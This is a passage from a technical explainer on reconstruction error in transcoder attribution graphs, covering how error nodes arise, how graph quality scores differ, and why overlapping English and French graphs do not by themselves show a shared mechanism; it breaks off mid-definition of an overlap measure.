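# Reconstruction error in transcoder attribution graphs and claims that two prompts share a mechanism

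## How a transcoder attribution graph is built and where its error nodes come from

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one token (a word or a piece of a word) of its output. Its nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, internal units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and the candidate next tokens. The number on each arrow shows how much one node increased or decreased the value of a later one. The current method dates from March 2025. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings, and one of its first uses was to compare how a model processes the same question in different languages.

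Suppose a model completes the prompt *The opposite of "small" is "* with "big" and its French counterpart, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, with "grand". A researcher draws a graph for each prompt and finds many of the same units in both, including one for smallness, one for opposites and one for largeness. Anthropic, which developed the method, reported a similar result for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Willison (2025) summarized it as showing that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found nearly identical representations across languages, in models trained for the purpose.

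The graph depicts a more readable substitute for the model, plus correction terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. Nobody can read these terms, and those for the French prompt may contain something quite different from those for the English one. The graphs alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the model uses one circuit for antonyms in both languages. That conclusion depends on what the correction terms contain, which follows from how researchers build the graph.

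### What the substitute replaces

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x_pre + Σ_h attn_h(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

In the first line, the attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. In the second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token position separately, adds its own output. Both steps only add to the vector at a position, so that vector is a running total of everything earlier layers added there. Interpretability researchers call this total the residual stream.

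Attention heads are easier to analyze than MLPs. An attention head first computes a pattern, which sets how much each position draws from each earlier one, and then moves information according to that pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the second step is linear. In an MLP, every neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. Examining the neurons one by one doesn't help much, since a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

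In an attribution graph, a feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Dunefsky and colleagues describe one in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early open model. The tokens that activate it most strongly include *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, so it evidently responds to Polish and similar surnames.

### Transcoders and what they leave out

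A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict the output of a model's MLP layer from that layer's input. It is much wider than the MLP it imitates, but only a few of its units are active at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by an encoder and a decoder:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Each feature has a row of W_enc, which determines how strongly the feature responds to x, and a column of W_dec. The output is the sum of these columns, each scaled by its feature's activation.

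The training loss has a term for accuracy and a term for sparsity:

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term penalises the gap between the true MLP output and the prediction. The second penalises the total activation, which keeps most features at zero. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A larger λ gives a shorter list of active features, which is easier to read, but makes the prediction worse. Some reconstruction error is therefore there by design. More features and more training can reduce it, but omitting a computation that would take too many features to express can still lower the loss.

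Sparse autoencoders, which predate transcoders, use the same architecture to reconstruct a set of activations from itself. They show which features are present, but the MLP still sits between one layer's features and the next, which makes it hard to trace how one affects the other. A transcoder replaces the MLP in this analysis. An early feature's direct influence through the residual stream on a later feature at the same position is then the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Of these terms, only the activation depends on the prompt.

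Dunefsky and colleagues trained one transcoder per layer, on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Later writers call this arrangement a per-layer transcoder, or PLT: its features write only to the output of their own layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced attribution graphs in their current form, mostly used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ for the true MLP output there, the activations and the reconstruction are:

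a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec,ℓ′→ℓ a_ℓ′

JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and passes larger values through unchanged. The loss again adds an accuracy term and a sparsity term, summed this time over all layers (ℓ) and all features (i):

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i,ℓ‖ · a_i,ℓ)

The function tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

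PLT graphs tend to have longer paths than CLT graphs, because models often repeat or amplify the same information at layer after layer and a PLT needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:* the PLT graph of Ameisen and colleagues contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break them. However, the CLT's causal structure differs from the underlying model's. In the same example, the PLT graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, but the CLT graph did not. For a model with L layers, a CLT also needs roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT with the same number of features.

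### The replacement model and its corrections

With a trained transcoder in hand, the first step is to run the underlying model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. Attention works as usual. The features, however, now read a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have already distorted, so errors build up from layer to layer. The largest CLT for their smaller model picked the same next token as the underlying model on 50 per cent of test prompts. (They had left out the easy cases, keeping only tokens that the underlying model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.)

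A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. So for each prompt under study Ameisen and colleagues build a second version, the local replacement model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which carries the technique over to diffusion models, the family behind many image generators, spells out the changes. Start from the underlying model and run it once on the prompt, recording what happens. Then make these substitutions:

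- Keep the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values, so that each head becomes a linear operation.
- Keep the normalisation denominators fixed too. (Layers rescale the residual stream before they read it, and dividing by the size of a vector is a nonlinear step.)
- Replace each MLP by its transcoder, and add back the recorded reconstruction error as a constant.

The error at layer ℓ and token position t is a vector, the part of the true output that the transcoder missed:

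e_ℓ,t = y_ℓ,t − ŷ_ℓ,t

Each layer has one error vector at every token position. The smaller of the two models in *Circuit Tracing* has 17 layers with an MLP, so a ten-token prompt produces 170 error vectors. Each becomes an error node in the graph.

The local replacement model reproduces the underlying model's output exactly. Both models start from the same token vectors. Attention at the first layer gives the same result in both, because the frozen pattern is the one the underlying model computes. The transcoder then contributes ŷ and the constant contributes y − ŷ, which add up to y. The next layer therefore receives the same input in both models, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the final output.

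The local replacement model matches the original model's output on the prompt however poor the transcoder is. If a transcoder outputs zero for every input, ŷ is zero, the error is the whole MLP output, and the local replacement model still gives the right answer with the right probability. The resulting graph would have error nodes but no active features, and would explain nothing about what the MLPs compute. As Shi and colleagues point out, the agreement on a fixed prompt holds by construction, and it covers the computation assigned to error nodes as well as the part the features recovered. An exact match on both the English and the French antonym prompts is therefore no evidence that the features account for either answer. The 50 per cent figure for the uncorrected replacement model does test the features, because that model runs without the error terms.

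The agreement also holds only for the prompt in question. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether language models plan their words ahead, notes that the local replacement model is identical to the original only on one input, because the error terms are specific to that input. The English antonym prompt and the French one each have their own frozen attention patterns and error vectors. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate away from it. They add that exact agreement does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

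### Edges, and why nothing points at an error node

After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is the threshold inside each feature. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so the effect of one node on another has an exact value. For a source feature s with activation a_s and a target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge as:

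A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

w_s→t = Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} (W_dec,s→ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ→t W_enc,t

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at one place in the residual stream affects another, with the MLPs blocked and the attention patterns and normalization denominators held fixed. One can also write J as a sum over routes, along which information either stays at its position in the residual stream or moves to a later position through an attention head. The weight w adds up the contributions from all these routes. The formula is simpler for an error node, where w is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the error vector after J has been applied to it.

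The quantity that a feature compares with its threshold is its pre-activation, h_t. By linearity this is the sum of the incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s A_s→t

The sum runs over prompt tokens, features and error nodes. Implementations differ in how they handle constant terms. *DifFRACT* combines the biases into one extra number for each target and leaves it out of the graph.

To illustrate with made-up numbers for the antonym case, suppose a "largeness" feature has a pre-activation of 10 on both prompts. In the English graph, an "opposite" feature contributes 6, a "small" feature 3 and error nodes 1. In the French graph, the "opposite" feature contributes 2, the "small" feature 1 and error nodes 7. All three features appear in both graphs, and the largeness feature is equally active in both, but most of its input in the French graph comes from error nodes and is therefore unexplained.

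An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't be traced back past it. In the underlying model, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed depended on earlier layers, but in the local replacement model it is a recorded constant with no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues say that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". If the real route from *petit* to *grand* runs through a step that the transcoder failed to capture, the graph shows only the end of that route, starting at an error node partway through the model.

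Because attention is frozen, the edges record what it moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. This gap is separate from reconstruction error, and no error node marks it.

The graph is computed backwards, one target at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a single backward pass from a feature's input gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on that feature. The older approach of switching features off one by one needed a separate run of the model for each. The graph ends at the most likely next tokens. Their software includes the top ten, or fewer if fewer are enough to make up 95 per cent of the probability.

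### From the full graph to the one people look at

A complete graph is unreadable. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune. They replace every edge by its absolute value and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1, which gives a matrix M. Then they add up the strengths of paths of every length:

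B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

From B they calculate how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. By default they keep the nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of that influence, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about five hundred. The size of the graph depends heavily on the threshold. One of their graphs has 236 nodes at a setting of 0.95 and 55 at the default of 0.8. Because each prompt's graph is pruned separately, a feature active on two prompts can easily be kept in only one of the graphs.

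In the last step, the researchers group related features by hand. For the invented name *The National Digital Analytics Group (N*, which the model completes with *DAG*, three separate features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one "supernode". They did this throughout because they had found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. The published diagram for this prompt has a few tidy paths, from each word to its initial letter and from the initials to "say DAG". The paths are tidy partly because people decided which features count as doing the same job. People make the same kind of judgement when they label a box "opposite" in both an English and a French graph.

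### Which models have transcoders

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product. Outsiders had no access to either model's weights, so they could not check a graph against the model it was meant to describe.

That changed within months, when two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open-source library called circuit-tracer. Anthropic's announcement says two of the original paper's authors mentored them. The library computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change a feature's activation in the underlying model to see the effect. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and traced a Spanish prompt as one of their demonstrations. People who don't write code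 can use it through the website Neuronpedia. By November 2025 users could choose among PLTs for Gemma-2 (2B), Llama-3.2 (1B) and the Qwen-3 family, and CLTs for the Gemma and Llama models. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which belongs to a fork of the project, now also lists PLTs for Gemma-3 at up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Neuronpedia (2026) has since added a tool whose graphs also trace attention.

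The library needs ready-made transcoders, and training them takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a two-million-feature CLT on Gemma 2 2B, and some 3,800 hours for a five-million-feature one on the 9B version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library for this training. They trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on a machine with eight H100s. They used 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. Storing the model's activations would have taken about 20 terabytes, so they compressed them to around 4. Most of that saving came from rounding, which introduces an error of 12.5 per cent into the stored values, so a transcoder trained on them learns from slightly inaccurate targets.

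With these tools, anyone can run the English and French comparison and see how much the result depends on the choice of transcoder. One set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of different sizes are available for Gemma-2 (2B). Tracing the same prompt with each gives three graphs of the same model, with different features and error nodes.

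## How much of a graph is error, and what the error contains

Researchers mostly use five numbers to describe how good a transcoder and its graphs are. Reconstruction error compares vectors inside the model. Top-1 agreement and KL divergence compare the replacement model's outputs with the underlying model's. The replacement score and the completeness score are calculated from the attribution graph itself. The same transcoders can rank differently depending on which number is used, so a statement like "the graph explains 80 per cent of the answer" means little unless the reader knows which number it is based on.

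### What each number measures

The normalised reconstruction error is the size of the missing part of the MLP outputs relative to the whole, usually summed over many tokens:

error = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y‖²

Many papers subtract the average output from y in the denominator and call the result the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. One minus the FVU is the explained variance. Under the formula above, a perfect transcoder scores 0, one that always outputs zero scores 1, and one that does worse than that scores more than 1. Every direction in the vector counts equally, whether later layers respond to it strongly or not at all. Because the error is an average, it can be low even for a transcoder that fails badly on a few kinds of text.

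Top-1 agreement is how often the replacement model, run without error corrections, picks the same next token as the underlying model. It doesn't measure how close the two models' probabilities are. Suppose the underlying model gives "big" 60 per cent and "large" 30 per cent, while the replacement model gives them 35 and 34. The models agree, even though the replacement model barely favors "big". If one model instead gives the two words 41 and 40 per cent and the other gives them 40 and 41, the models disagree, even though their probabilities for these words are almost the same.

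KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the underlying model and the replacement model give to token v, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

If all other tokens are treated as one, this comes to about 0.17 in the first example and 0.0002 in the second, which is the more sensible order. Neither output measure shows where in the model a discrepancy arose, and errors can cancel and leave the output correct. Both measures are also strict. Ameisen and colleagues call top-1 agreement a "hard" evaluation because one mistake at any step can ruin the result.

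The two graph scores are more lenient because every layer in the local replacement model receives the correct input. Both scores start from the normalised matrix used for pruning. Every path traced backwards from the output ends at a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of total path strength that comes from paths ending at prompt tokens.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node t, take the share ε_t of its input that comes from error nodes, and weight the rest by the node's influence I_t on the output:

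completeness = Σ_t I_t (1 − ε_t) / Σ_t I_t

The output node has an influence of 1. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on transcoder design, therefore calls completeness a local score and replacement a global score.

### A graph with four edges

A very small graph is enough to see how far apart the two scores can be. It has one token, one feature, one output and two error nodes:

- token → feature: 0.6
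- error A → feature: 0.4
- feature → output: 0.7
- error B → output: 0.3

Only one path leads from the token to the output, and its strength is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The path from error A has a strength of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the one from error B 0.3. The replacement score is therefore 0.42. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.7 of its input from a feature, while the feature has a weight of 0.7 and gets 0.6 of its input from a token:

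(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.12 / 1.7 ≈ 0.66

In this graph, 58 per cent of the path strength starts at an error node, though the completeness score of 0.66 could on its own suggest that most of the graph is explained. Longer paths widen the gap between the replacement and completeness scores. If the chain had a second feature that also got 0.6 of its input from the node before it and 0.4 from an error node, the replacement score would drop to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, but completeness would fall only to 0.65.

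Both scores can also understate the influence of error when contributions cancel. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one earlier feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. The total is 2, and half of it comes from the error node. If the feature's threshold is 1.5, the feature would be off without that contribution. But the scores use absolute values, so the error node counts for only 1 part in 20, and the feature appears 95 per cent explained.

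### Why a small error vector can decide a feature

Reconstruction error has a similar weakness, because a later feature reads only one direction of the vector. For example, an MLP output with two numbers, y = (3, 1), might have the reconstruction ŷ = (2.5, 1.2). The error vector is then (0.5, −0.2). Its squared length is 0.29, against 10 for y, so the normalised error is 2.9 per cent, which would be excellent for a real transcoder.

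A later feature that reads along the direction (1, −2) receives 3 − 2 = 1.0 from the true output. The reconstruction provides 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1 of that and the error vector provides the other 0.9, so nearly all of the feature's input is unexplained.

Conversely, a large error can have no effect on this feature. With ŷ = (1, 0), the error vector is (2, 1) and the normalised error is 50 per cent, but the error contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to the feature. A small error is harmless only if later layers are insensitive to its direction. The percentage doesn't show whether they are, but the edges of an attribution graph do, at least for the one prompt.

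### Published values

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the research model 18L had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent per layer, with an average of 88 active features per token. This error was enough to reduce top-1 agreement to 50 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the error was 21.7 per cent, even though that CLT was three times as large and had 235 active features per token.

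The graph scores come from several sources. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on 18L. Draye and colleagues give rounded values for the CLTs they trained with CLT-Forge. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares keeping a fixed number of features active in each layer with keeping a fixed total across the layers.

| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Measured on |
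|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 18L, one prompt |
| PLTs, 10 million features (Ameisen and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.78 | 18L, the same prompt |
| CLTs from CLT-Forge (Draye and colleagues) | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B |
| Shared budget of 360 features (*Cross-Layer TopK*) | 0.617 | 0.902 | average of 100 prompts |
| Fixed number per layer, 360 in all (*Cross-Layer TopK*) | 0.577 | 0.894 | the same 100 prompts |

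The first two rows describe two graphs for a single prompt, not averages. The prompt is *Examiner interviews are available via*, which the model continues with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over 260 prompts, but they present the averages only in a chart. They concluded from it that moving from PLTs to CLTs brought the largest improvement, and that adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

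On the telephone prompt, the CLT and the PLTs have nearly equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores, and path length probably explains most of the difference. On another prompt, an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. If each step in the CLT graph keeps 80 per cent of the strength, 2.3 steps keep 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60. At 78 per cent per step, the PLT graph's 3.7 steps keep about 0.40. These figures are rough and mix two prompts, but they are close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. A CLT's higher replacement score may therefore be due more to shorter paths than to better reconstruction at each step.

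The number of active features also affects the replacement score. A third design in *Cross-Layer TopK*, based on JumpReLU, had the worst FVU of the four but the second-best replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes the high replacement score to the design's 452 active features per token, which give influence more routes through the graph. Similarly, the CLT-Forge transcoders explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, but their replacement scores are around 0.8. I would not compare rows of the table from different papers, since the models, prompts and sparsity levels all differ.

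### What pruning adds to the error

All of this concerns the full graph, which nobody reads. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated completeness after pruning, counting every removed node as error. For one prompt with an invented acronym, they give four versions of the same graph:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
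| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The model, the transcoder and the prompt are the same in every row. At the default setting, 30 per cent of the weighted input comes from error nodes or from features that have been removed from the graph. At 27 nodes, which a person can take in at a glance, the share is 42 per cent. A reader can still look up the removed features in the full graph, but not the contents of an error node.

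Some features never enter the graph. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* restricted attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, on the grounds that the rest were unlikely to matter. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for long prompts, in which features the algorithm has not yet explored count as errors.

The published diagrams, which have only a handful of labelled boxes, leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them, because they often omit parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. Omitting these parts is reasonable when explaining one prompt but riskier when comparing two, since the two could differ in the omitted parts.

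### Better reconstruction without better predictions

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) showed that a transcoder with a lower reconstruction error does not always produce a replacement model that behaves more like the original. Piotrowski also co-wrote circuit-tracer.

They compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute made from the MLP's own neurons. At each token they kept the most active neurons and set the others to zero, treating positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate units. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, this worked badly at first, with an FVU above 1. They then trained a single linear map to correct the pruned output, which brought KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although FVU remained substantially higher than theirs. Extra learned terms, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, lowered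 FVU further but not KL. The KL advantage also appeared in other models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. I think that's right, with one reservation. They trained the linear map partly to reduce KL, whereas the usual transcoder loss covers only reconstruction and sparsity, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training target. The extra terms are better evidence for the conclusion, because adding them improved reconstruction but not predictions.

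The replacement score, which is built into graph software, can rank substitutes differently from KL divergence. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, transcoders from Google's public Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, though a different set of transcoders did not. The score also depends strongly on sparsity. An MLP with no neurons removed scores 1.0 but is no easier to interpret.

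Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but around half of all activations in late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in addition cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

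The other features did much worse in a test of how the MLP responds to small changes. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features together reached about 0.05. A transcoder can thus predict a layer's output fairly well while getting the layer's sensitivities mostly wrong.

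Many features also depend on the random seed used in training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in that seed. Two transcoders with a million features each had about 22,000 close matches, which accounted for 13.7 per cent of activations. In the pair with 32,000 features each, the matches accounted for 29.6 per cent. About half of the matching features in the larger pair were neuron features, compared with more than three quarters in the smaller pair. In one type of transcoder, the other features had barely moved from their initial values during training. Such features need not lower a transcoder's scores. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result on sparse autoencoders in which researchers kept the learned directions close to random ones, and several standard scores were nearly as high as after full training.

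A feature that appears in both an English and a French graph might well have no close equivalent in a retrained transcoder. Its share of the computation could be spread over other features or end up in the error.

Transcoder features still have some advantages over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that they were far better at detecting particular two-word phrases. The best feature responded to the intended phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons into units that represented the colour more cleanly, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such units. Their main results cover per-layer transcoders on mostly English text. They also examined two cross-layer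 transcoders (CLTs) and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the model, which would make the CLT's advantage on replacement scores less meaningful.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders that the error is not noise

Error vectors are deterministic, because the MLP and the transcoder are both fixed functions and the same input always produces the same error. It is an open question whether the error has structure that later layers use. If the errors acted like random noise with no particular effect on later features, one could ignore them when comparing two prompts.

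Most of the direct evidence concerns sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders, and the two kinds of error can contain different things. The error of an autoencoder on the residual stream can contain anything that any earlier layer wrote, while a transcoder's error contains only the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their autoencoder reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that in later work by Heimersheim and others, this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two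 real activations. A plausible reading is that models are more sensitive to the directions in which their activations normally vary, and that autoencoder errors tend to lie in those directions.

Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error can be predicted from the activation. They used autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations, and tested them on 97,000 others. The regressions explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the size of the error. For the error vector itself, including its direction, they explained between 15 and 72 per cent, depending on the autoencoder. The length of the reconstructions does not fully explain this predictability. Reconstructions from Gemma Scope are about 10 per cent too short, but if that alone made the error predictable, the predicted error would point along the activation, with a cosine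 similarity near 1. The actual value was around 0.5.

Part of the error therefore consists of whole directions that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn. Engels and colleagues call this predictable part the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. To compare them, they trained a new autoencoder on each. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. So the nonlinear error seems to contain fewer features that a bigger autoencoder could learn. At a fixed sparsity, the nonlinear error in middle layers stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew. Both errors made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

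They also found that large autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. In the first few layers, the token's identity predicted the size of the error better than the activation did. Two matched prompts in different languages consist largely of different tokens, so their errors in those layers could easily differ in size as well as content.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) tested the effect of removing error nodes from circuits for four variants of a subject-verb agreement task. The circuits had autoencoder features and error nodes for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well even large circuits could perform. *RelP* (2025) confirmed this using a different method to trace the circuits, and found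 that removing the attention and MLP error nodes did much less harm.

A transcoder's error is closest to the MLP case, so the more alarming of these results doesn't carry over directly. But the milder result is only modestly reassuring, because the residual-stream error nodes were still in place and may have carried some of what the removed nodes had contributed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also found that removing just a few feature nodes destroyed performance on the task even with every error node in place, so the error could not substitute for the features in these circuits.

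A drop in performance is also not enough to establish what a removed error node contributed. The node may contain information about the subject of the sentence, or it may only keep the activations within the range that later layers can handle. In the second case, removing it would break the model without losing any specific information.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) provides a more precise test, again on autoencoders. It changed the model's activations and put the exact resulting values of later features into the graph. The graph reproduced the effect almost perfectly when the error was recomputed after the change, but was off by an average of 0.269 logits when the error was held at its old value (a logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability). Since the feature values were exact both times, the mistake came entirely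 from the frozen error. Transcoder attribution graphs freeze their error vectors in the same way.

### Evidence from transcoders

Direct studies of transcoder error are scarcer. The clearest example in *Circuit Tracing* is a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what activated the refusal features. Presumably the model represented something about those words that the transcoder had no features for. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the prompt is far from typical training text. They attribute such gaps partly to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents.

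The combined influence of error nodes may also be informative. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier to detect faulty reasoning steps from the structure of their transcoder graphs. Its inputs included the total and average influence of the error nodes, the number of active features, and measures of how well connected the graph is. The researchers hypothesised that a sparse, fragmented graph may indicate that information flow has broken down. Such a classifier can use differences in the amount of error between steps even if nobody knows what the error contains.

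The refusal example and the comparison with neurons suggest that what a reconstruction misses can matter a lot or very little. On the scrambled request, the error nodes apparently carried the most important part of the computation. But in Gemma 3 4B, a substitute with a much larger reconstruction error made better predictions, so a good deal of what it failed to reconstruct can't have mattered much. An error node on *small* and one on *petit* may be equally large, and all five numbers could be the same for both prompts, even if one node contains a step towards the answer and the other contains nothing that later layers use.

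## From overlapping graphs to a shared mechanism: the argument and its gaps

When Anthropic announced its first attribution-graph results, it said that Claude sometimes works in a conceptual space "that is shared between languages". The company had translated simple sentences into several languages and traced the overlap in how Claude processed them. Inferring a fact about the model from overlap between graphs takes several steps, and reconstruction error can invalidate most of them.

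### Four meanings of "the same circuit"

Someone who says that a model uses the same circuit for the English and French antonym prompts could mean any of four things:

- The same features are active. For example, a "small" feature and an "opposite" feature are active on both prompts.
- The same features are connected in the same way. On both prompts, "small" and "opposite" raise a "largeness" feature by similar amounts.
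- The same parts of the underlying model are causally responsible. Disabling a particular set of attention heads and neurons would ruin both answers.
- The model carries out the same algorithm. It might identify the scale that the adjective belongs to and move to the other end of it in both languages, rather than recalling *petit* and *grand* as a memorised pair.

A researcher can check the claims about features and connections against the two graphs, but the claims about causal responsibility and the algorithm are about the underlying model. A shared-mechanism claim is a claim about the algorithm, but papers usually support it with evidence for one or more of the other claims.

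Features have to be active to be connected, but otherwise one of these claims can be true while another is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards outputting 9, but they also fed later features that used 9 as an intermediate result. A plain sum and this longer expression could therefore have the same addition features active while different connections determine the answer. A model could also use the same algorithm with different parts, for example if it stored English opposites in one group of neurons and French opposites in another but looked them up in the same way.

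A claim that two prompts share a mechanism can also be partly true. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) had language models judge texts in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as yes or no. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a label instead. The researchers traced one circuit per format through the model's own attention heads and MLPs. On a grammar task, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the label circuit. They concluded that a shared stage forms the judgement and separate later stages turn it into the requested format.

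### How to measure overlap

The usual measure for features is intersection over union, or IoU. If F_A and F_B are the sets of features active on prompts A and B, then

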